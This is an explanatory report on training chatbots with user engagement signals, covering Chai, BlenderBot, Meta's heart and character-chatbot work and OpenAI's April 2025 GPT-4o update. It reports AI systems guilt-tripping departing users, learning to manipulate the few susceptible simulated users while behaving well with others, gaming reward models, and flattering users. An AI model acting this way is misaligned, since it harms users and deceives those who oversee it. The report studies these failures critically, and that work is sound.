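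The training method was Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each possible next word. The estimate for one word depends on the highest estimate among the words that could come after it. Suppose three continuations would each bring a reward of 1, but the log has few examples like them and the estimates come out at 0.4, 1.1 and 1.9. Q-learning uses the 1.9, so the estimate for the earlier word is also too high. A bot still chatting with people would try the overrated continuation, receive a reward of about 1 and correct the estimate. Training on a fixed log doesn't allow this correction, so the bot drifts towards replies for which it has the least evidence.

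Jaques and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty that kept the bot close to its pretrained model. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every reply and always used the full 30 tokens, producing lines like "where did you say to me?" The penalised bot wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Crowdworkers rated the bots from 1 to 7 on five qualities, and the total rose from 11.9 to 14.0 with the penalty, and to 14.7 when the learning rule was also changed.

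When each reward was used alone, sentiment gave the highest total (15.4), followed by questions (14.7). Conversation length scored 13.6, laughter 13.0 and similarity 12.4. The margins of error were about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the order of the middle scores is uncertain. A bot trained on explicit up and down votes scored only 13.0, because people seldom voted even when instructed to. A footnote reports that the trained bots drew more of the reactions they were trained to draw than the pretrained model did, but people did not rate their quality any higher.

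### Chai rewards replies that keep users chatting

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company inferred labels, called pseudo-labels, from its users' behaviour.

The first pseudo-label, continuation, marks the last K replies in a conversation as bad and all earlier ones as good. The second, retrying, marks a reply as bad if the user pressed the button that generates a new one. The third is a rating of one to four stars, which the app requests for 5% of replies.

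A small reward model (GPT-2, with 124 million parameters in most tests) learnt to predict these labels from the recent conversation. It then picked the best of four replies from the chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels. This was best-of-n sampling, so the chatbot itself received no reinforcement learning.

Chai assigned new users at random to one of three reward models or to the plain chatbot and followed them for thirty days. The table shows changes relative to the plain chatbot.

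| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Retry rate | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the reward models changed what users did. The percentages are relative, though, so a 30% gain in retention could mean that 13 of every 100 new users were active on day 30 instead of 10. The abstract reports both this 30% gain and conversations up to 70% longer, but the reward model with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

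The first two rows are the most informative. Predicting continuation lengthened conversations most but retained the fewest extra users. A retry is a complaint about a particular reply, while most conversations probably end for reasons unrelated to the last message. But the continuation label exists for every reply and every user, whereas retries come only from users who press the button.

Users rated few replies, and gave four stars to 84% of those they did rate. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, but one trained to predict at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, which suggests that most of the information was in the few bad ratings. Slower replies also shortened conversations, by 3% with one second of added delay and by 6% with two, even though the bot's text was unchanged.

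### Longer conversations can be worse ones

Chai trained its reward model on user behaviour and then judged its chatbot by the same kind of behaviour, so its tests could not show whether the longer conversations were better. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had outsiders judge quality in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. The paper's data came from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta had put on a public website. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), its users were adults in the United States who could leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

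Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on each signal and used it to choose among 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model labelled which replies were controversial or unfriendly.

| Signal used to choose the reply | Lead over the original chatbot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
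| The user replied | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replied with at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user replied joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. The signal "the user replied" is the same as Chai's continuation label with K = 1. Rewarding it brought no improvement here and made the replies more controversial, perhaps because people answer when provoked. Users' long answers can also be angry ones. Rewarding joy in users' responses avoided this problem, although Pang and colleagues note that a bot trained to avoid controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

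Some companion apps also prolong chats by manipulating users who say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 farewells to popular apps, including Chai. The bots answered 37% of them with tactics such as guilt or a hint that they had something more to tell. In controlled experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app. The audit does not show that training on engagement produced these messages, but a reward for continuing the conversation would score any message that kept the user chatting as a good reply.

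Retention is a better measure of benefit than the length of one chat, but a user who keeps coming back is not necessarily better off. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users twice, links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This is a correlation, and it may arise because lonely people use companions more.

### Heart reactions in Meta AI

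Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict this reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so they built a training set of a million replies, 10% of which had hearts. The reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, read up to ten turns of conversation and estimated the probability of a heart.

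Han and colleagues first used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in how often real users gave hearts. But the test could not show what would happen once a chatbot was trained to raise the score, because none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with three rewards at once. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgements. Varying the weight on the third reward, hearts, produced three chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts from real users.

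| Weight on hearts | Replies given a heart | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The first gain is uncertain because there were so few hearts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. The second is clearly real but amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies.

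Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because only differences between reward scores matter. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the reply of the chatbot without the heart reward about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 about 56%. The safety violations in the table are failures on adversarial prompts, so they do not show how often violations occur in ordinary use.

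People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. As the "bye" column shows, the Meta AI chatbot with the largest weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it answered "Bye! Take care" turn after turn. Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one without. Training on replies had similarly pushed BlenderBot towards provoking people, because users reply and give hearts for reasons other than quality.

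This result raises doubts about the original choice of signal. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to return in the second week. But this was a correlation across users, and friendly users may both give hearts and come back. It did not show that a chatbot that collects more hearts will keep more users, and Han and colleagues worry that the goodbyes could reduce long-term engagement.

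People mostly give hearts for a reply's tone. The trained chatbots wrote more cheerfully, at almost the same length, and gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It also gave some proper refusals low scores because few people give a heart to a refusal, and filtering the training data barely helped.

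Hearts also lack the control that comparisons provide, because a reply with a heart and one without have usually gone to different users in different moods. Han and colleagues tested whether this matters by keeping only one reply from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The reward model's accuracy fell by only about 3%. That is encouraging, but the labels still came from crowdworkers who had seen both replies, so the test didn't include the moods and habits that influence real hearts.

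A check of average behaviour can also miss harm to a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were open to manipulation. The models learnt to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else, though real users may be harder to tell apart than simulated ones. Meta has also used signals of this kind to train its character chatbots, and OpenAI has used thumbs-up data to train ChatGPT.

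### Learning from what the user writes next

A message like "I said YES or NO only" shows what was wrong with a reply, while a heart only marks a reply as liked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from users who shared their logs in return for free access. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of user messages as new attempts with feedback and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback. This feedback is therefore common, but it comes mostly from long conversations that have not gone well.

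The main method has three steps:

1. A model rewrites the reply that drew the feedback, using what the user wrote next.
2. The rewrite and the original become a comparison, with the rewrite as the winner. A reward model discards rewrites that score below the original, and a further filter removes low-quality pairs.
3. DPO trains the policy on these comparisons, together with a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations.

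Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had an LLM judge compare its replies with ChatGPT's originals. Before this training, the model's win rate was 32.5%. Training on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised it to 46.3%, and training on rewrites made with the feedback raised it to 52.0%. About 14 of the 20 points came from rewriting and filtering, and about 6 from what users had written. In a related test, the method gained 2.5 points without filtering and 23.4 with it. Ten human participants also preferred the trained model to the original Llama model in 73% of comparisons.

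To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced its replies with ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. As a result, the users were complaining about replies that were no longer in the training data.

The second method covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 replies, a reward model scores them using the summary of the user's preferences, and the best and worst replies become a preference pair for training. This improved personalisation but raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only slightly, to 77.9% from 77.0% for the same training without the summaries.

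Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were more sceptical. They found that users sometimes praised a model for complying with a harmful request. Training on replies rewritten in response to complaints helped on short, simple questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of this pessimism to LLM judges. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to fix them. A small model fixed 43% without feedback and 78% with it, while a large model fixed 86% and 96%. In the cases where the large model succeeded only with feedback, an LLM judge preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time, little better than chance. With feedback from real users the figure was 34%, but that result is weaker because human checkers agreed poorly with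 the automatic test of whether a problem had been fixed.

Even accurate feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

### Turning follow-ups into rewards in 2026

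*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat, without any comparisons. The model matched or beat conventional reward models, and it improved as the data covered more users.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a reward model nor a rewrite. Their method shows the model the user's next message and recalculates the probability of every token in the reply it follows. The signal for each token is

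log π(token | conversation, next message) − log π(token | conversation)

Suppose the probability of a chatty opening word falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when the user's complaint, "just give me the answer", is added to the model's context. The difference in log probability is log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, so training makes that word less likely in similar conversations. For tokens the complaint does not affect, the difference is near zero. If the user changes the subject, the difference is near zero for almost every token in the reply, so unrelated messages do little damage.

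Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2, and from 13.7% to 16.2% on a creative writing test. With randomly chosen conversations, the results were 50.7% and 14.0%. The gains are small, and the logged replies came from older ChatGPT models, not the policy in training. The method also cannot distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to wear down the model's safeguards. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a continually learning model towards unsafe behaviour.

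Researchers are now applying the idea to agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains personal agents during use, based on repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) starts from a single piece of feedback on one attempt at a task. A model turns the feedback into a rubric, the agent retries the task several times in a saved copy of the original workspace, and the model scores each attempt against the rubric. One piece of feedback can therefore produce a group of scored attempts for GRPO, but if the model misinterprets the feedback when it writes the rubric, the error affects every score.

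## Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Meta trains its character chatbots on both comparisons that people are paid to make and signals from users. People can create a character on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web by writing its name, traits and instructions, and can share it for others to chat with. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind these characters. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight to users between August 2024 and March 2025.

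The stated goal was engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much. Meta can measure engagement only after people have used a model, so training requires a substitute that can score any reply immediately.

### One round of training

Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. **Sample conversations.** Meta filters logged chats for privacy and safety, drops near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. At least 10% of the samples are the first turn of a conversation, and no single character may supply more than 3%.
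2. **Collect judgements.** In static annotation, a trained annotator reads an existing conversation and judges the last reply. In interactive annotation, the annotator chats with the character and judges every turn. Annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrite a poor reply.
3. **Train the reward models** on these judgements, and train smaller models to predict user signals.
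4. **Select replies by rejection sampling.** The best-scoring of several replies to each recent prompt joins the training set if its reward clears a threshold. Some of these replies come from models with 405 billion parameters, although Meta deploys only the 70-billion-parameter ones.
5. **Fine-tune** Llama 3.1 70B on the selected replies, together with safety examples, image requests and general-purpose data.
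6. **Apply DPO** to a small set of comparisons, as a quick patch for urgent safety and style problems.
7. **Run online reinforcement learning** on recent prompts.

The last step trains only the final reply of a fixed, logged conversation. Nie and colleagues chose this to avoid simulating whole conversations.

Meta trained two kinds of reward model on the annotators' comparisons. The pointwise model, the usual kind, scores each reply separately. The pairwise model reads both replies together and estimates which one an annotator would choose. Meta used the pairwise model only for evaluation, as a separate check on a policy trained to maximise the pointwise score. Before training either model, Meta removed pairs in which the replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the models would not learn to reward those features by themselves.

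### Breadth and depth

Before a full release, Meta ran an A/B test. It usually gave the new model to a random 10% of traffic and the current model to another 10%, then compared the two groups over seven days on two measures:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total activity ÷ number of users with any activity

Activity here is a total for each user, such as messages sent. Suppose that 20 of 100 users in the control group each chat on two days and send 30 messages in total. Breadth is 40 active days out of a possible 700, or 5.7%, and depth is 30. Now suppose that with the new model, 20 users do the same and ten more each chat on one day and send six messages. Breadth rises by a quarter, to 7.1%, but depth falls to 22, although nobody has chatted less. Depth can also rise because casual users have left. Random assignment makes the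 two groups comparable, but not the active users within them, so depth is safest to read alongside breadth.

The table gives the change in each measure with its approximate 95% margin of error. The last two columns show how often the pointwise reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's. User prompts come from the public, and internal prompts come from Meta's testers and contractors.

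| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Aug 2024) | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (Sep) | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (Sep) | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (Oct) | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (Nov) | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (Jan 2025) | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
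| 14 (Feb) | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (Mar) | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 8's inclusion is doubtful, since its breadth fell slightly and neither of its changes is distinguishable from zero. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) clearly gained on both measures.

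Some of this came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which Nie and colleagues credit with a 1.7% gain in breadth, the version's entire gain. In version 10 the model began sending pictures unasked, which they call the main driver of engagement in that release.

If each version's gain had lasted and built on the one before, the eight results would compound to gains of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Seven-day tests cannot show that this happened, because some of the interest in a new model may be novelty. Nie and colleagues report that total engagement kept growing over the period, but attribute only part of the growth to the models.

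The chatbots also got better at staying in character. When testers gently challenged them, the share of replies that an LLM judge found to break the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The rate ended near 16% in version 15 on a broader set of prompts, which is probably a better guide to ordinary use. Scores on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions, rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7, which brought the chatbots close to the 87.5% scored by Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size.

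### The failure of version 12

Version 12 was the best release by reward model score, the measure its training had pushed up. On 70.7% of user prompts, the reward model scored version 12's reply above version 11's. Among real users, however, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%.

The new version's win rate on the internal prompts had been a warning sign. It was only 43.7%, which means that the same kind of reward model rated the new version worse than its predecessor. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had fitted the policy too closely to the user conversations behind the reward model and had pushed it towards replies where the scores were unreliable. This is overoptimisation in a commercial product, measured by users' behaviour instead of Gao and colleagues' gold reward model.

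The pairwise model failed to detect the problem with version 12, giving it a win rate of 66.8% on user prompts, the highest of any version. Both reward models started from the same Llama weights and learnt from the same comparisons, so they probably shared many of the errors that the policy had exploited.

Nie and colleagues also describe a spike in emojis in versions 11 and 12, which they corrected by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data. The figures in their appendix don't support this, with emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% for version 10 and 27.8% for version 1. The description may be based on a different set of prompts, but emojis are a weak explanation for what went wrong.

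Afterwards the team aimed to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. This resembles stopping training early, since a policy with a lower win rate has usually changed less. However, the 65% limit is a poor guide to which versions were good. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% and gained 18.2% in depth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but their appendix gives a win rate of 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth of any version.

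Their other new rule, to watch for a gap between the two win rates, looks more useful. Version 12's gap was 27 points, and the next largest was 11. The internal win rate was also informative on its own. The three versions that scored about 50% or less on internal prompts (8, 12 and 15) also had the three smallest changes in breadth. Eight versions are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense if internal prompts were further from the data the policy had been overfitting.

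A milder sign of the same problem appeared before the launch. Across versions 2 to 7, human annotators preferred each new version to the previous one in 51.3% of comparisons on average. The reward model's average estimate was 56.3%, and its estimate was higher than the annotators' figure for every version.

### A reward model that goes out of date

The final preference model chose the same reply as the annotators in 74.6% of static comparisons and 65.0% of interactive ones. Interactive judgements may be harder to predict because those annotators steer the conversation themselves and have personal expectations of the next reply, whereas static annotators read somebody else's chat.

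These averages include batches the model had already trained on. The next table shows the accuracy of four successive reward models on four batches of interactive comparisons.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
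| November 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Each model did little better than chance on batches newer than its training data. Accuracy on a batch rose by about 12 points or more once it joined the training data, so the newer preferences were predictable, but not from older ones. Accuracy on later batches held up better for static comparisons, at roughly 55% to 62%.

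Part of the explanation may be that each new policy has already stopped making the mistakes its reward model could detect, so annotators then compare pairs that differ in ways the reward model has not yet learnt to score. Changes in the characters, the users and the product would have the same effect, and Nie and colleagues do not separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a team that kept optimising against September's reward model until December would by then have been following a score with almost no connection to annotators' preferences.

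Annotators also disagreed, which raises the question of whether to pay several people to judge each pair. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs from user traffic, then trained reward models on three versions of the data. The first included only the pairs on which all three agreed, the second included every label, even conflicting ones, and the third included one randomly chosen label per pair.

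Extra annotators are more useful for the test set than for the training set, at least for a judgement as subjective as which reply is more engaging. They made little difference to training: on unanimous pairs, the three pointwise models scored 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for a baseline without this training. They made a large difference to testing. On pairs with one randomly chosen label, the baseline scored 59.0% and the trained models between 58.9% and 60.2%, so a team with only such a test set would have seen almost no improvement. Unanimous pairs are also easier, so 71% overstates how well the reward model would do on an ordinary pair.

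### Fresh prompts

Prompts went stale, as reward models did. In one A/B test, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The prompts include the model's own earlier replies, so old prompts train the policy to continue conversations it would no longer have.

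The choice of algorithm had a smaller effect. GRPO beat online DPO by 1.5% in breadth. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of newly written replies. Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO does better because it uses the scores of all the replies it generates for a prompt, while DPO uses only which reply in a pair was better.

The team first chose training prompts on which the model's replies earned low average rewards. But rewards for different prompts are not comparable, and long conversations happened to get low scores, so the training set ended up with four times too many role-play and romantic chats. The team then switched to prompts where rewards varied most across several replies, which are also the ones GRPO can learn most from.

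### User signals as a supporting vote

Meta trained models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue within ten minutes, react with a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write explicit feedback. It kept only continuing and thumbs-up, and used them only as extra scores when ranking replies for rejection sampling. Nie and colleagues found four faults that made the signals unsafe as a direct reward:

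- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do give one to the final answer, so the model learns to favour long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a chat, amid thanks and flattery. The heart reward in the Meta AI chatbot had the same fault and produced needless goodbyes.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different share of positive reactions from others, such as image requests. A model can predict the reaction by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
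- A user who was already pleased tends to stay pleased, so the model gives too much weight to the mood of earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues also cite "the V12 experiment" as a reason for this decision. This suggests that version 12 used user signals directly in reinforcement learning, although they don't say so when they describe its failure.

In a small study, the two surviving signals mostly agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. This agreement makes them reliable in one sense, but it also limits what they can add to the preference model, and it would not reveal any error they share with it.

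A biased signal does limited damage in rejection sampling because it can only affect which of a few existing replies enters the training set. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score.

### Emojis and other habits of style

To avoid mistaking style for quality, Meta tracks features such as length, formatting, emojis and phrases like "I feel like". It compares their frequency in the replies annotators chose with those they rejected, and in the samples rejection sampling kept with those it discarded. It then checks the model's output after every stage of training. If a feature is much more common in the chosen replies or kept samples, the next round of training may exaggerate it.

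In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the conversation histories, since a language model tends to imitate the style of earlier turns. The reward model could also have contributed indirectly. If it gave higher scores to a gushing tone, which remains after emojis are removed, the chatbot could have learned to use more emojis along with that tone.

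Cleaning the prompts and the fine-tuning data helped. The model had overused "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", each in 3% to 4% of cases. A program that removed such phrases from the data cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

By contrast, the reward model did cause a fault with Hindi, because it favoured English replies even when the user wrote in Hindi. To correct this, Meta collected extra comparisons and added examples to the fine-tuning and DPO data. On a test set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

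### Engagement as target and yardstick

Annotators chose the more engaging reply, the reward model learnt to predict their choice, and the A/B test measured how much people chatted. Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they did not measure its effect on users' mood or friendships, or whether users were glad of the time they had spent. A version that made people lonelier would have counted as an improvement if they chatted more. Each version had to pass safety checks and a red-teaming review, but the published results include only rates of needless refusal, not of harmful replies.

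Engagement is a reasonable target for entertainment, since people stop talking to a dull character. Meta's approach has an advantage over Chai's continuation label, because an annotator can mark down a reply that makes a user feel guilty for leaving. How much this protects users depends on the guidelines, and annotators who have to pick the more engaging reply may not object to flattery. The share of replies that an LLM judge classified as positive in sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which Nie and colleagues count as progress.

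A randomised trial on the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B, comes closer to providing the missing measurement. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend the user by displaying emotion, claiming personal experience and showing interest in the relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and participants had short chats with the model every weekday for four weeks.

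In the first session, participants rated the friendlier models 11 points more engaging than the more distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A seven-day test would fall in the early part of that decline. Participants never found the friendlier models more helpful, but they reported 6 points more sadness when conversations with them ended. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health.

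The trial tested a model that researchers had deliberately made friendlier, not one trained for engagement, and participants chatted because the study required it. It found no benefit, which is different from finding harm. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a week of higher engagement means a better companion. It also suggests that ratings from brief conversations, which RLHF usually relies on, overstate how much people will like a friendly model later.

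Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem is that some outcomes are easier to record than others. Providers can collect preferences and clicks immediately and in bulk, but they learn about regret or progress towards a goal weeks later, if anyone asks. The paper calls for providers to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, in which users could choose between an assistant that complies, one that thinks along with them and one that challenges them. It acknowledges that tracing these later outcomes back to particular replies would still be hard.

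Others have criticised Meta's product decisions. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported that Meta's internal standards had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Current and former employees told him that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on boosting engagement, and two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, made a more general criticism, telling Horwitz that the best way to sustain usage is "to prey on our deepest desires to be seen". Horwitz also described a cognitively impaired man of 76 who suffered a fatal fall on his way to meet a Meta character that had told him it was real and given him an address. His account does not link that character's behaviour to the training that Nie and colleagues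 describe.

Zuckerberg argues for companion chatbots on the grounds that most people have fewer friends than they would like, and that chatbots will probably add to human relationships without replacing them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the passages about children in the company's standards were errors and that Meta had removed them. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, he also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

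In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents block characters and see which topics their teenagers discuss. Mosseri and Wang (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, that replacing human interaction was "not our aim". Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026 while it built a new version. The same article reported that in October Meta let parents see the topics their children discuss in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations. All of these measures concern minors, and none changes what the training rewards.

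## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta decided against using thumbs-ups as a direct reward for its character chatbots, but OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgement. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after starting the rollout.

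### From launch to rollback

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May it published a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), with more about the training and the tests.

The reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between chats) and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

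The combined model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score replies to fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no sycophancy test that models had to pass before launch.

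OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, despite its testers' unease. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even small updates. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI also said it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

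### Gaps in OpenAI's explanation

In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It has not said what the primary signal was or how much weight the votes received, and it has published no experiment that removes the changes one at a time. The votes are therefore a plausible but unproven main cause. OpenAI also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. Its first account describes votes as a regular part of training, so it is unclear exactly how the April signal differed from earlier practice.

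Several changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the combined reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.5, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.2 towards flattery. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.3, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change separately could miss the problem.

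The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the update had trained the model to get thumbs-up votes. Chai's tests had the same weakness.

### When raters prefer an agreeable falsehood

Evidence that human feedback can reward sycophancy predated the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 label how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

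Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won a comparison, though no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. Rewarding both qualities is harmless unless the user believes something false, in which case the two conflict.

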